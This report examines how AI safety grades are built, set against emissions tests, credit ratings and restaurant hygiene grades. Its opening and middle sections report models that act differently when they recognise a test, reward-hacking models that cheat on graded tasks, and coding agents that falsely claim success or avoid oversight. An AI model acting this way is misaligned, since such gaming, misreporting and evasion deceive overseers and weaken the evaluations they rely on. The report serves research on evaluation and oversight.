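The most direct comparison of tests with real use found that models behaved worse in tests, the opposite of what these experiments suggest. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7%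 of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, presumably because they took the warning for part of the attack. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved the results a long way in opposite directions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

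Volkswagen's software always made the cars look cleaner than they were, so a regulator who knew about it also knew that the tests understated emissions. With AI models, the error can go in either direction, so a grader can't correct for it by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

### Why no designer has to intend it

Volkswagen engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests. An AI model can learn to do something similar without anyone programming it, because training strengthens whatever helps the model score well, and thinking about how an answer will be scored often helps.

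*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post from OpenAI, describes a stage of o3's training that was meant only to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though none of the training tasks were alignment tests. The model also thought more about graders and oversight in general. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this broader increase, which also occurred in a setting where the length stayed about the same. The researchers didn't find that this made o3 behave better. Its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change in one test that they examined closely, and it stayed high or rose in many others.

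A model can also learn from its training tasks to behave differently in tests. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blogger's account of the study, says that the model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary Claude on alignment tests that had nothing to do with grading. When the researchers told the model that it would be graded and made a grader visible, it misbehaved on the alignment tests too. It had learned something close to having one character for tests and another for everything else, though nobody had designed it that way.

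### Which remedies suit AI

Fines could deter a developer from entering a special version of its model in a test, but they can't deter behaviour that the developer didn't intend or notice. Training a model not to mention tests would also be a mistake. OpenAI warns that training against a model's written reasoning may only make the problem harder to detect, and the grader would then lose one of its main measurements.

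Secret tests still help against training that fits known benchmarks. They help less against evaluation awareness, because a model can notice that a situation looks contrived even if it hasn't seen it before. Testers therefore have to make their tests more realistic with each new generation of models, much more often than the car testers update theirs.

A grader could also run each test several times, telling the model different things about whether it is being tested and what the test measures, and publish how much the score changes. A large change, like Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7%, would be a reason to withhold a grade. A small change would be a weaker reason to give one, since the model might have recognised every version as a test.

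Measurement in use has the best record against a product that can detect when it is being tested. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, a non-profit research lab. About 2% contained a severe case of falsely claiming success, and about 2% contained a severe case of avoiding oversight. A sample of that size would give a grader around 170 cases of each, enough to compare with the rates in a test. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work inside OpenAI and judge how well the company's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

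Developers hold most of the records of real use, so outsiders will usually depend on their cooperation. The engineers who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating could work without the company's help, because they needed only a few cars, portable equipment and a public road.

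## Deciding what will depend on the grade

Attaching a consequence to a grade gives people a reason both to act on it and to distort it. In 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen confessed to cheating on emissions tests. If approval had not depended on emissions, the road tests that exposed the cheating would have embarrassed the company but cost it far less.

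### How credit ratings became law

US bank regulators had used credit ratings since the 1930s, but ratings spread through American law after a 1975 rule for stockbrokers. The rule makes a broker reduce the value of the securities it owns by set percentages, called haircuts, before counting them as capital. SEC (1975) allowed smaller haircuts on bonds with good ratings from at least two "nationally recognized" agencies. For a bond maturing in five to ten years, the haircut was 7% with two investment-grade ratings and 15% without them.

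The purpose was narrow, according to SEC (1997), but ratings were soon used in other rules. Congress used them in a 1984 law on mortgage securities, and the SEC used them to decide what money market funds could buy. The SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005) acknowledges that state laws, foreign regulations and private contracts had also come to rely on ratings, although the SEC had still not defined what counted as a recognised agency.

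The main test for recognition was whether the biggest users of ratings already trusted the agency. Newcomers struggled to pass it, because investors had most reason to use the ratings that counted under the rules. Only five agencies were recognised in 1997. The SEC's *References to Ratings of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2008) asked whether the rules had put an "official seal of approval" on ratings and made investors less careful.

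### What one notch can cost

Under the international bank rules of 2004, known as Basel II, a bank using the standard method needed $4 million of capital for $100 million of loans to companies rated A. It needed $8 million if the companies were rated anywhere from BBB+ to BB−, and $12 million below that. This table compares those steps with the added risk. It uses S&P's average default rates since 1981 and assumes that the bank loses half of each bad loan and that capital costs it 10% a year:

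| Rating change | Extra expected loss per year | Extra capital | Yearly cost of that capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to BBB | $45,000 | $4 million | $400,000 |
| BBB to BB | $210,000 | None | None |
| BB to B | $1,185,000 | $4 million | $400,000 |

The step from A to BBB adds the least risk, but it raises the bank's required capital as much as the step from BB to B. The step from BBB to BB doesn't raise it at all. Capital is meant for bad years, so it should be larger than the average loss, but that doesn't justify requiring more capital for one step and not for a riskier one. A borrower rated A− would therefore lose a lot from a one-notch downgrade, while one rated BBB+ could fall several notches without affecting its bank's required capital.

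Limits on what investors may own create another cutoff. Many pension funds and insurers can hold few or no bonds rated below BBB−. When an agency lowers a bond from BBB− to BB+, many of its owners may have to sell at once, and the price can fall by more than the added risk justifies.

### AIG's downgrade triggers

American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, had sold protection against losses on about $78 billion of CDOs. The contracts required AIG to hand over collateral if the CDOs lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. By the end of July 2008, it had handed over $16.5 billion in collateral.

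Naked Capitalism's *AIG Downgrades of Monday Do Not Trigger Collateral Posting for Swaps* (2008) quotes AIG's estimate of the collateral it would have to post after a downgrade. If Moody's cut its rating to A1 or S&P cut it to A+, AIG might have to post another $10.5 billion. One more notch would add only about $1.1 billion. AA and A companies default at almost the same rate, so the first notch reflected a very small increase in risk.

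On 15 September, Moody's cut AIG from Aa3 to A2 and S&P cut it from AA− to A−, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008). ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral* reports that AIG then had to find another $14.5 billion. The next day, the Federal Reserve pledged $85 billion to save AIG, and the rescue later grew to $152 billion.

S&P said it downgraded AIG partly because the company had become less able to meet demands for collateral, and the downgrade then increased those demands. An agency in this position changes the risk it is reporting. A company that might have found the money and deserved its old rating may instead fail after a downgrade, which makes the downgrade look right.

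AIG had also lent out its insurance subsidiaries' securities and put the proceeds into mortgage investments, losing at least $21 billion, according to *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015). With losses of around $50 billion across the two businesses, AIG would probably have needed help even without the triggers. But the triggers forced it to come up with billions of dollars when it was least able to borrow, and left almost no time to arrange a sale or a private loan.

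### What the 2010 reform removed

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told all federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other standards. The act didn't change private contracts, foreign laws or state insurance rules. Insurers' capital requirements still depend on ratings, so insurers shop for private ones.

Replacements for credit ratings were hard to find. Some people had suggested statistical models or market prices in the 1990s, but the SEC said in 1997 that models would probably work only for bonds that trade often and would be no use for a company that had never sold bonds to the public. The brokers' trade association also preferred ratings because they were simple and objective.

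SEC (2014) removed ratings from the 1975 rule, more than three years after the act. Brokers now decide for themselves whether a bond has only a "minimal amount of credit risk", following written procedures that can still use ratings. This gives the decision to the firm that benefits from a smaller haircut. US bank regulators instead apply the same capital requirement to all ordinary company loans under their standard method, however risky the company. That removes the jump in requirements between grades, but it rewards banks for choosing riskier borrowers, who pay more interest while the bank holds the same capital.

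Regulators who write an AI grade into law could face the same difficulty later. They could drop a bad grade more easily if they had kept a second measure in use from the start.

### Letter grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County attached few legal consequences to its restaurant grades, so most of the consequences came from diners. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card for its window, with an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. The county closed a restaurant only for scoring below 60 twice in a row or for a severe problem such as an infestation.

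*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that diners responded to restaurants' hygiene grade cards. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points on average.

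Part of that rise may have come from more lenient inspectors. Before the cards, the scores formed a smooth curve, but afterwards a large spike appeared at exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think the most likely reason is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. Although the letter was only advice to diners, it was worth enough money to restaurants to distort the scores.

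In the study's most famous result, Jin and Leslie concluded that the cards had cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by about 20%. They compared these admissions with those for other digestive disorders, in Los Angeles and in the rest of California, from 1995 to 1999. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of the debates it identified.

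Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions in their own trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. But admissions varied too much for them to detect even a 20% effect, so they re-examined the Los Angeles grades using hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and decades of reported illnesses. These showed a huge salmonella outbreak across Southern California in the years before Los Angeles introduced grade cards, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one large egg ranch. Cases were already falling when the cards were introduced. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

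They also ran the original model on the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. The estimated "effect" there was about the same. The model assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. After they corrected this and used the neighbouring counties as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory cards was zero.

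Replying in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by the decline relative to the rest of the state but accept that it is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest the cards may also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. That could explain some of Orange County's fall in 1998, but not its falls in 1996 and 1997, before the cards existed.

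The re-analysis is more convincing than the original study on illness. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so it doesn't rule out an effect from the cards. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores, so those still stand. Public letter grades can therefore change what customers and businesses do, but we can't tell from the Los Angeles data whether fewer people got sick.

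How a grade reaches people also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants on the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages cut those intentions by a further 9%, and the study reports that the alert made a restaurant less likely to receive another.

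### Designing the consequences

An automatic trigger works quickly and leaves no room for favours, but it also acts on every error in the grade. It makes most sense where waiting would be more dangerous than acting on a mistake. For example, a poor alignment grade could automatically stop a developer from giving a model new powers. Taking the model away from hospitals that already rely on it could do harm, so in that case a poor grade should start a review with a deadline. If every customer's contract let the customer leave at the same grade, a developer could lose all its customers in one day after a small downgrade, much as AIG had to hand over cash under its contracts all at once.

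Consequences can also grow in steps as the grade worsens. Until 2021, a US life insurer needed about $1.3 million of capital for $100 million of bonds rated BBB−, and $4.5 million if they were rated BB+. The requirements are now about $2.2 million and $3.2 million, so a downgrade from BBB− to BB+ raises the requirement by roughly $1 million instead of $3.2 million. However, the change also encouraged rating shopping. An AI developer could respond to a slightly worse grade by adding monitoring, and to a much worse one by removing the model's access to outside systems.

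Any grade with consequences also needs an expiry date. Los Angeles inspected restaurants about twice a year, and an owner could pay $161 for one extra inspection. An AI grade should expire early if the developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools. But when a grade expires only because the testers are behind schedule, the consequences should be mild, since a backlog isn't evidence of danger.

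Publishing component scores alongside the overall grade lets people base each decision on the score relevant to it. A bank that lets a model make payments needs to know how often the model exceeds its instructions, and good marks for politeness shouldn't help the model qualify. Publishing the number behind a letter grade also makes the cutoff between grades less misleading. Diners who see "A, 90" and "B, 89" can tell that the two restaurants are almost equally clean.

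### When a developer can change its own rule

AIG couldn't cancel the triggers in its contracts because the other parties were entitled to the money, but an AI developer that sets its own capability thresholds can rewrite them.

Anthropic first published its thresholds in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

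Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It relies more on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July. Outsiders can't rely on a threshold that the company can change at any time, even though revisions can improve a policy.

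Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons. The argument has some force, because if one careful developer pauses and the others don't, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. Critics reply that the promise was supposed to hold even when it was hard to keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a widespread view among close observers that Anthropic broke its commitments, and says that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Competition was also easy to foresee in 2023, so Anthropic could have written an exception for it into the first version.

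Other developers have made similar changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pause commitments, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". The reviewers include prominent critics of the industry, but OpenAI's framework partly supports their finding. The April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly.

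Even if the rule stays the same, a threshold can distort the tests. Staff who know that one more point would stop an expensive training run are under more pressure than an inspector deciding between an 89 and a 90. Developers should therefore publish how close each model came to the threshold, so outsiders can check whether results cluster just below it.

A developer could make its thresholds harder to abandon by promising that any weaker rule will apply only to models whose training starts at least six months later. It could also publish what the old rule would have required of each new model. To address the worry about competition, several developers could agree to pause together if any of their models crossed a shared threshold, with an outside body checking the results. Smaller consequences would also help, because a company is more likely to keep a promise to delay one release by a month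 than one to stop development indefinitely while its rivals continue.

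## Checking the grades now given to AI developers and models

When a developer can rewrite its own thresholds, outsiders have more reason to want a grade that the developer doesn't control. Several organisations now publish such grades for companies, models or the software built around models. Developers also score their own models. All these grades involve the same steps as hygiene ratings and crash-test ratings, so readers can examine each step in the same way.

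### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives AI companies letter grades twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies.

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public documents and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in the domains they knew about. They had a written grading scale, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on down to 0 for an F. A plus or minus raises or lowers the number by 0.3. It averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight.

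These are the results for the three leaders, with two recalculations from the printed letters:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| **Reported score** | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** |
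| Average of the printed letters | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Minimum rule | D+ | D+ | D |

Averaging a company's printed domain letters gives a lower score than the institute reports, because the institute averages the exact domain scores, which the letters only approximate. This happens for all nine companies, so the institute apparently rounds down when it converts scores to letters. The overall grades also fit that rule. Anthropic's 2.66 gets a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B− (2.7). If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B−, and one company would fail instead of three.

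OpenAI's score of 2.28 is graded C in the report's tables but C+ in its text. Axios reported the C. OpenAI had scored 2.31, a C+, in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), so by the tables its grade fell from C+ to C after a drop of 0.03 points. If four experts graded each domain, lowering three of their 24 grades by one step would be enough to reduce the score that much. The panel also gained a member between the editions, and the institute added two indicators. The downgrade is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI became less safe.

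The experts' freedom to choose weights makes some changes hard to interpret. Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, yet the grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−. One expert wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel also considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies', so the higher grade may be reasonable. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, and readers can't tell how much the dropped commitment lowered Anthropic's grade or how far the experts disagreed.

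Under the minimum rule, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, Google DeepMind gets a D and the other six companies fail. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, determines the grade in every case. The minimum rule would make the index useless for comparing the bottom six, but it would reflect the panel's most serious finding, that no leading company has a credible plan for controlling such AI. Averaging partly hides this finding because better marks for publishing information raise the overall grade.

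The index mainly grades companies. Only four of its 37 indicators are benchmark results that show how models behave. All four are in the current harms domain, which has nine indicators, so with equal weights they would make up about 7% of the overall score. Other indicators include the company's whistleblowing policy, whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. An endorsement may show that a company takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't make a released model behave better.

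The institute says it can't verify what companies report and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It also says that benchmark results probably understate real harm and that panel members' backgrounds shape their judgements.

Mistral, the French company that came last, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify. The objection is partly fair, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a copy on somebody else's computer. But Mistral could have published a safety framework or answered the survey, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said his staff had contacted the company many times. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, and both got a C− for current harms, while Mistral got an F.

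### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

Grades from the research group SaferAI are narrower, covering the companies' written frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of these documents from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. Each of four broad areas counts for a quarter of the total, a weighting fixed in advance. Saying that a company "will" do something earns a higher score than saying it "may consider" it.

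| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |

Anthropic leads by one point on the average, but the minimum rule would put OpenAI first with 28% and Anthropic second with 21%.

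The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it is a third of the way to being safe. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice on every criterion from any of the twelve companies. Compared with 54%, Anthropic's score looks better, but the median of 18% still looks poor.

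SaferAI documents its ratings much more fully than the Future of Life Institute does. It publishes the weights, and for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion it gives a score, the supporting quotations and its reasons. A company can therefore point to the exact judgement it disputes.

The researchers check whether a commitment is in the document, but not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. This is a large gap, which they acknowledge. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on the model's tests, although xAI's framework promised to share the results. Grok 4 also exceeded limits on cyberattack ability that xAI had set in the draft of the framework but removed from the final version.

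SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this in footnotes, but someone who saw only the ranking wouldn't know. The help could have raised G42's score even if the researchers graded it fairly, because a company advised by people who know the criteria can write a document that meets them.

The scores already need updating. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, not the current one, version 3.0.

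Both graders rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they worked independently. For safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, so an omission by SaferAI could affect both sets of grades. The graders still rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders, partly because SaferAI gives no credit for research or model reports.

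### Grades for how models answer

MLCommons grades chatbots instead of companies. Its AILuminate grades mostly compare a chatbot's rate of bad answers with that of a reference system. Suppose the reference gives bad answers 2% of the time. A chatbot with a rate of 1.8% is "Good", since that grade runs from 1% to 3%. If MLCommons switched to a reference with a rate of 1%, "Good" would run from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the same chatbot would lose the grade even though it hadn't changed. MLCommons keeps the prompts in its official test secret, which protects against designing to the test better than anything in either of the company grades.

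*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., September 2026) introduced a grade that readers can recalculate. Its Systemic Risk Index covers 18 models and four dangers named in the European Union's code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The index uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Developers may have trained their models on these items, so the researchers reword each one in several ways and build it into a realistic work scenario. Only the altered versions count towards the grade.

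A reader can choose between the average over all versions and the worst result for each item:

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |

The two OpenAI models swap places, but the differences are too small to matter. In the last two rows, Llama and Gemma look equally safe on average, but somebody who keeps rephrasing a harmful request would get Llama to comply much more easily.

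The worst-case score also depends on how many versions the testers try. If a model had an independent 10% chance of failing on each version, its average score would be 90, but its worst-case score over five versions would be about 59. Claude Haiku's worst-case score of 73 is higher, which suggests that its failures cluster on particular items.

The reader can also set how much a model's general ability counts against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is ability on a scale to 100 and *w* is the chosen weight, the result is:

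*s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

In an invented example, model A behaves well and is capable (*s* = 88, *c* = 50), while model B behaves worse but is less capable (*s* = 72, *c* = 15).

| Weight on ability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 72 |
| 0.25 | 76 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 78 |
| 1 | 50 | 85 |

At a weight of 0 the result is a condition rating, and at 1 it is close to a hazard class. Weights in between have the same weakness as the merged class for dams. At 0.5, for example, a weak model that behaves badly (*s* = 52, *c* = 15) gets 66, the same as model A, although the two need different remedies. General ability is also only a rough guide to hazard, since a mediocre model might be unusually good at hacking. But the slider at least makes the choice of weight visible, whereas most graders make that choice for the reader.

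Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mark the answers that have no fixed key. On a sample of 95 answers, they agreed with human markers nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make these two models, also make the five highest-scoring models in the index. Those scores may be fair, but models tend to give higher marks to models like themselves, so it would be worth checking the results with judges from other companies.

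Manipulation is the hardest category to measure. A human reviewer found that only half of the reworded manipulation items still tested the original harm, though the sample was just 16 items. Most companies also score lowest on manipulation, so if the lowest category score set the overall grade, the grade would often depend on the least reliable measurement.

The researchers asked 21 people to try the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it didn't represent. People can evidently explore a grade and still be unsure of its limits.

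The same letters mean different things in different schemes. A screen shown in the paper, apparently of the worst-case view, gives Anthropic a B+ and OpenAI a B, while the AI Safety Index gives them a C+ and a C. xAI ranks third of nine on that screen but seventh in the Index, with an F. Both rankings could be right, because Emmerson and colleagues test how Grok models respond to harmful requests, while the Future of Life Institute also counts xAI's weak governance and the reports that people used Grok to make sexual images of minors. Meta ranks fourth in the Index but seventh on the screen, where its result rests on two older Llama models.

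### Judging the same agents twice

The bridge inspection study sent many inspectors to the same bridges to measure how far they disagree. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar with AI judges. The researchers, mostly from the Indian company Algen.AI, designed a grade from 0 to 7 stripes for an AI agent's software. The grade covers 40 features, such as a limit on how long the agent can run and a requirement that a person approve actions with real effects.

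Three language-model judges rate each feature from 0 to 3, and fixed rules turn the ratings into stripes. An agent earns stripes for its weighted average, but low scores on certain safety features limit how many it can get. For an agent to get more than two stripes, its developer must also show the main safety features working in actual runs.

The researchers applied this to the code and documentation of 30 public agents. Nine got no stripes, 20 got one and one got two. If graded on the average alone, 19 agents would have got three or more. Changing the scoring weights altered at most one agent's final grade, while relaxing the minimum for safety features altered 13. Graders whose schemes also have minimums may therefore need to debate those more than the weights.

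When a new panel judged the same files, 27 of 30 grades stayed the same. In a second comparison, where the judges changed and in most cases the selection of files did too, only 11 of 22 grades stayed the same. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, the first comparison scored 0.79 and the second 0.09.

The judges saw a median of 11 files per agent, out of a median of more than 130. Whenever they couldn't rate a feature that the minimums depended on, the information they needed was elsewhere in the release. All nine grades of zero came from such gaps. The researchers report these grades as ranges, such as 0–1, so that readers don't mistake missing evidence for missing safeguards.

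All the judges came from one model family, so some of their agreement may reflect shared tendencies. Naik and colleagues also revised their rules after seeing the first results, which included no zeros and four grades of two stripes. They say the levels are not yet validated and shouldn't serve as a certificate or a public ranking.

The seven experts behind the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index all read the same evidence, which the institute's staff collected, so averaging their grades can't correct for anything the staff missed. Repeating the grading with evidence collected separately would test how much the grades depend on what the staff found, and would probably be more informative than adding an eighth expert.

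### Scores from automated audits

The automated audits in Anthropic's system cards come closest to a grade of alignment. They work like Petri. The judge, usually one of Anthropic's own models, scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on each trait and on misaligned behaviour overall, where lower is better. Anthropic then averages the scores.

The average can hide the difference between frequent small lapses and rare serious ones. Suppose two models each go through 1,000 situations. One scores a 3 on 100 of them, perhaps for flattering the user, and a 1 on the rest. The other scores a 10 on 22 of them, for sabotage, and a 1 on the rest. Both averages round to 1.2. Publishing how many transcripts received each score would show the difference.

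An average of 1.2 also can't be compared with a number from another company's system card. The other company may use different situations and a different judge, or may not use a 1-to-10 scale. OpenAI's forecasts from simulated conversations, for example, are rates of misbehaviour per 100,000 messages. Even the averages in two of Anthropic's own system cards are comparable only if both models went through the same version of the audit. Petri works on any company's models, so an outsider can run all of them through the same situations. The outsider could then rank the models, as long as their ability to recognise a test didn't distort the results.

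Gray Swan already runs the same tests on many companies' models. Its tracker, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, has 17 benchmarks. A single grade for Google would hide both Gemini 3.8 Flash's high rate of cheating on tests, mentioned earlier, and Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Argon was the best model at resisting such instructions, and attackers succeeded against it in 2.3% of cases within 15 attempts.

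According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings. Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on hidden instructions, at 94.3%. That result is some reassurance that the partnership didn't inflate Nvidia's marks.

### Six grades compared

Of the six grades below, only the automated audits are meant to grade a model's alignment as a whole, and only they are normally produced by the model's own developer. The Systemic Risk Index measures part of alignment, most directly in its tests for loss of control. AILuminate measures a narrower part, whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. The AI Safety Index includes alignment only through a few benchmarks. SaferAI's ratings don't measure alignment. AgentStripes doesn't either, since a misaligned model can run inside a well-built agent.

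The graders also don't fully agree on what alignment is. One of the AI Safety Index's experts argued that alignment is inadequate as a main safety strategy because models were arguably too compliant with users in cases involving suicide and cyberattacks. If alignment includes not doing what a model shouldn't do, those cases show a failure of alignment rather than too much of it.

None of the six has a published record like S&P's, which shows the failures that followed each grade. The "validation" column therefore mostly lists checks on whether the graders agree with one another.

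| Grade | Object graded | Meaning of one step | How scores combine | Who pays | Protection against gaming | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Company | Experts' opinion, on a written scale | Average of six domains | The institute; experts volunteer | Some evidence from outside the companies | None against later harm |
| SaferAI ratings | Safety framework | More complete or firmer commitments | Weighted average | SaferAI | Vague promises earn less | Researchers check one another's scores |
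| AILuminate | Chatbot | Mostly relative to a reference system | Share of bad answers | MLCommons, an industry consortium | Secret prompts | None against harm in use |
| Systemic Risk Index | Model, or a company's models | Band of test scores | Reader chooses average or worst case | Academic and non-profit researchers | Reworded prompts and new scenarios | Humans marked a sample of answers |
| AgentStripes | One release of an agent | More safeguards, or stronger evidence for them | Weighted average with minimums | The researchers and their company | Higher levels need proof from actual runs | Repeated judging |
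| Automated audits | Model | Relative to models in the same audit | Average over transcripts | Usually the developer | Situations that adapt to the model | Limited checks against conduct in use |
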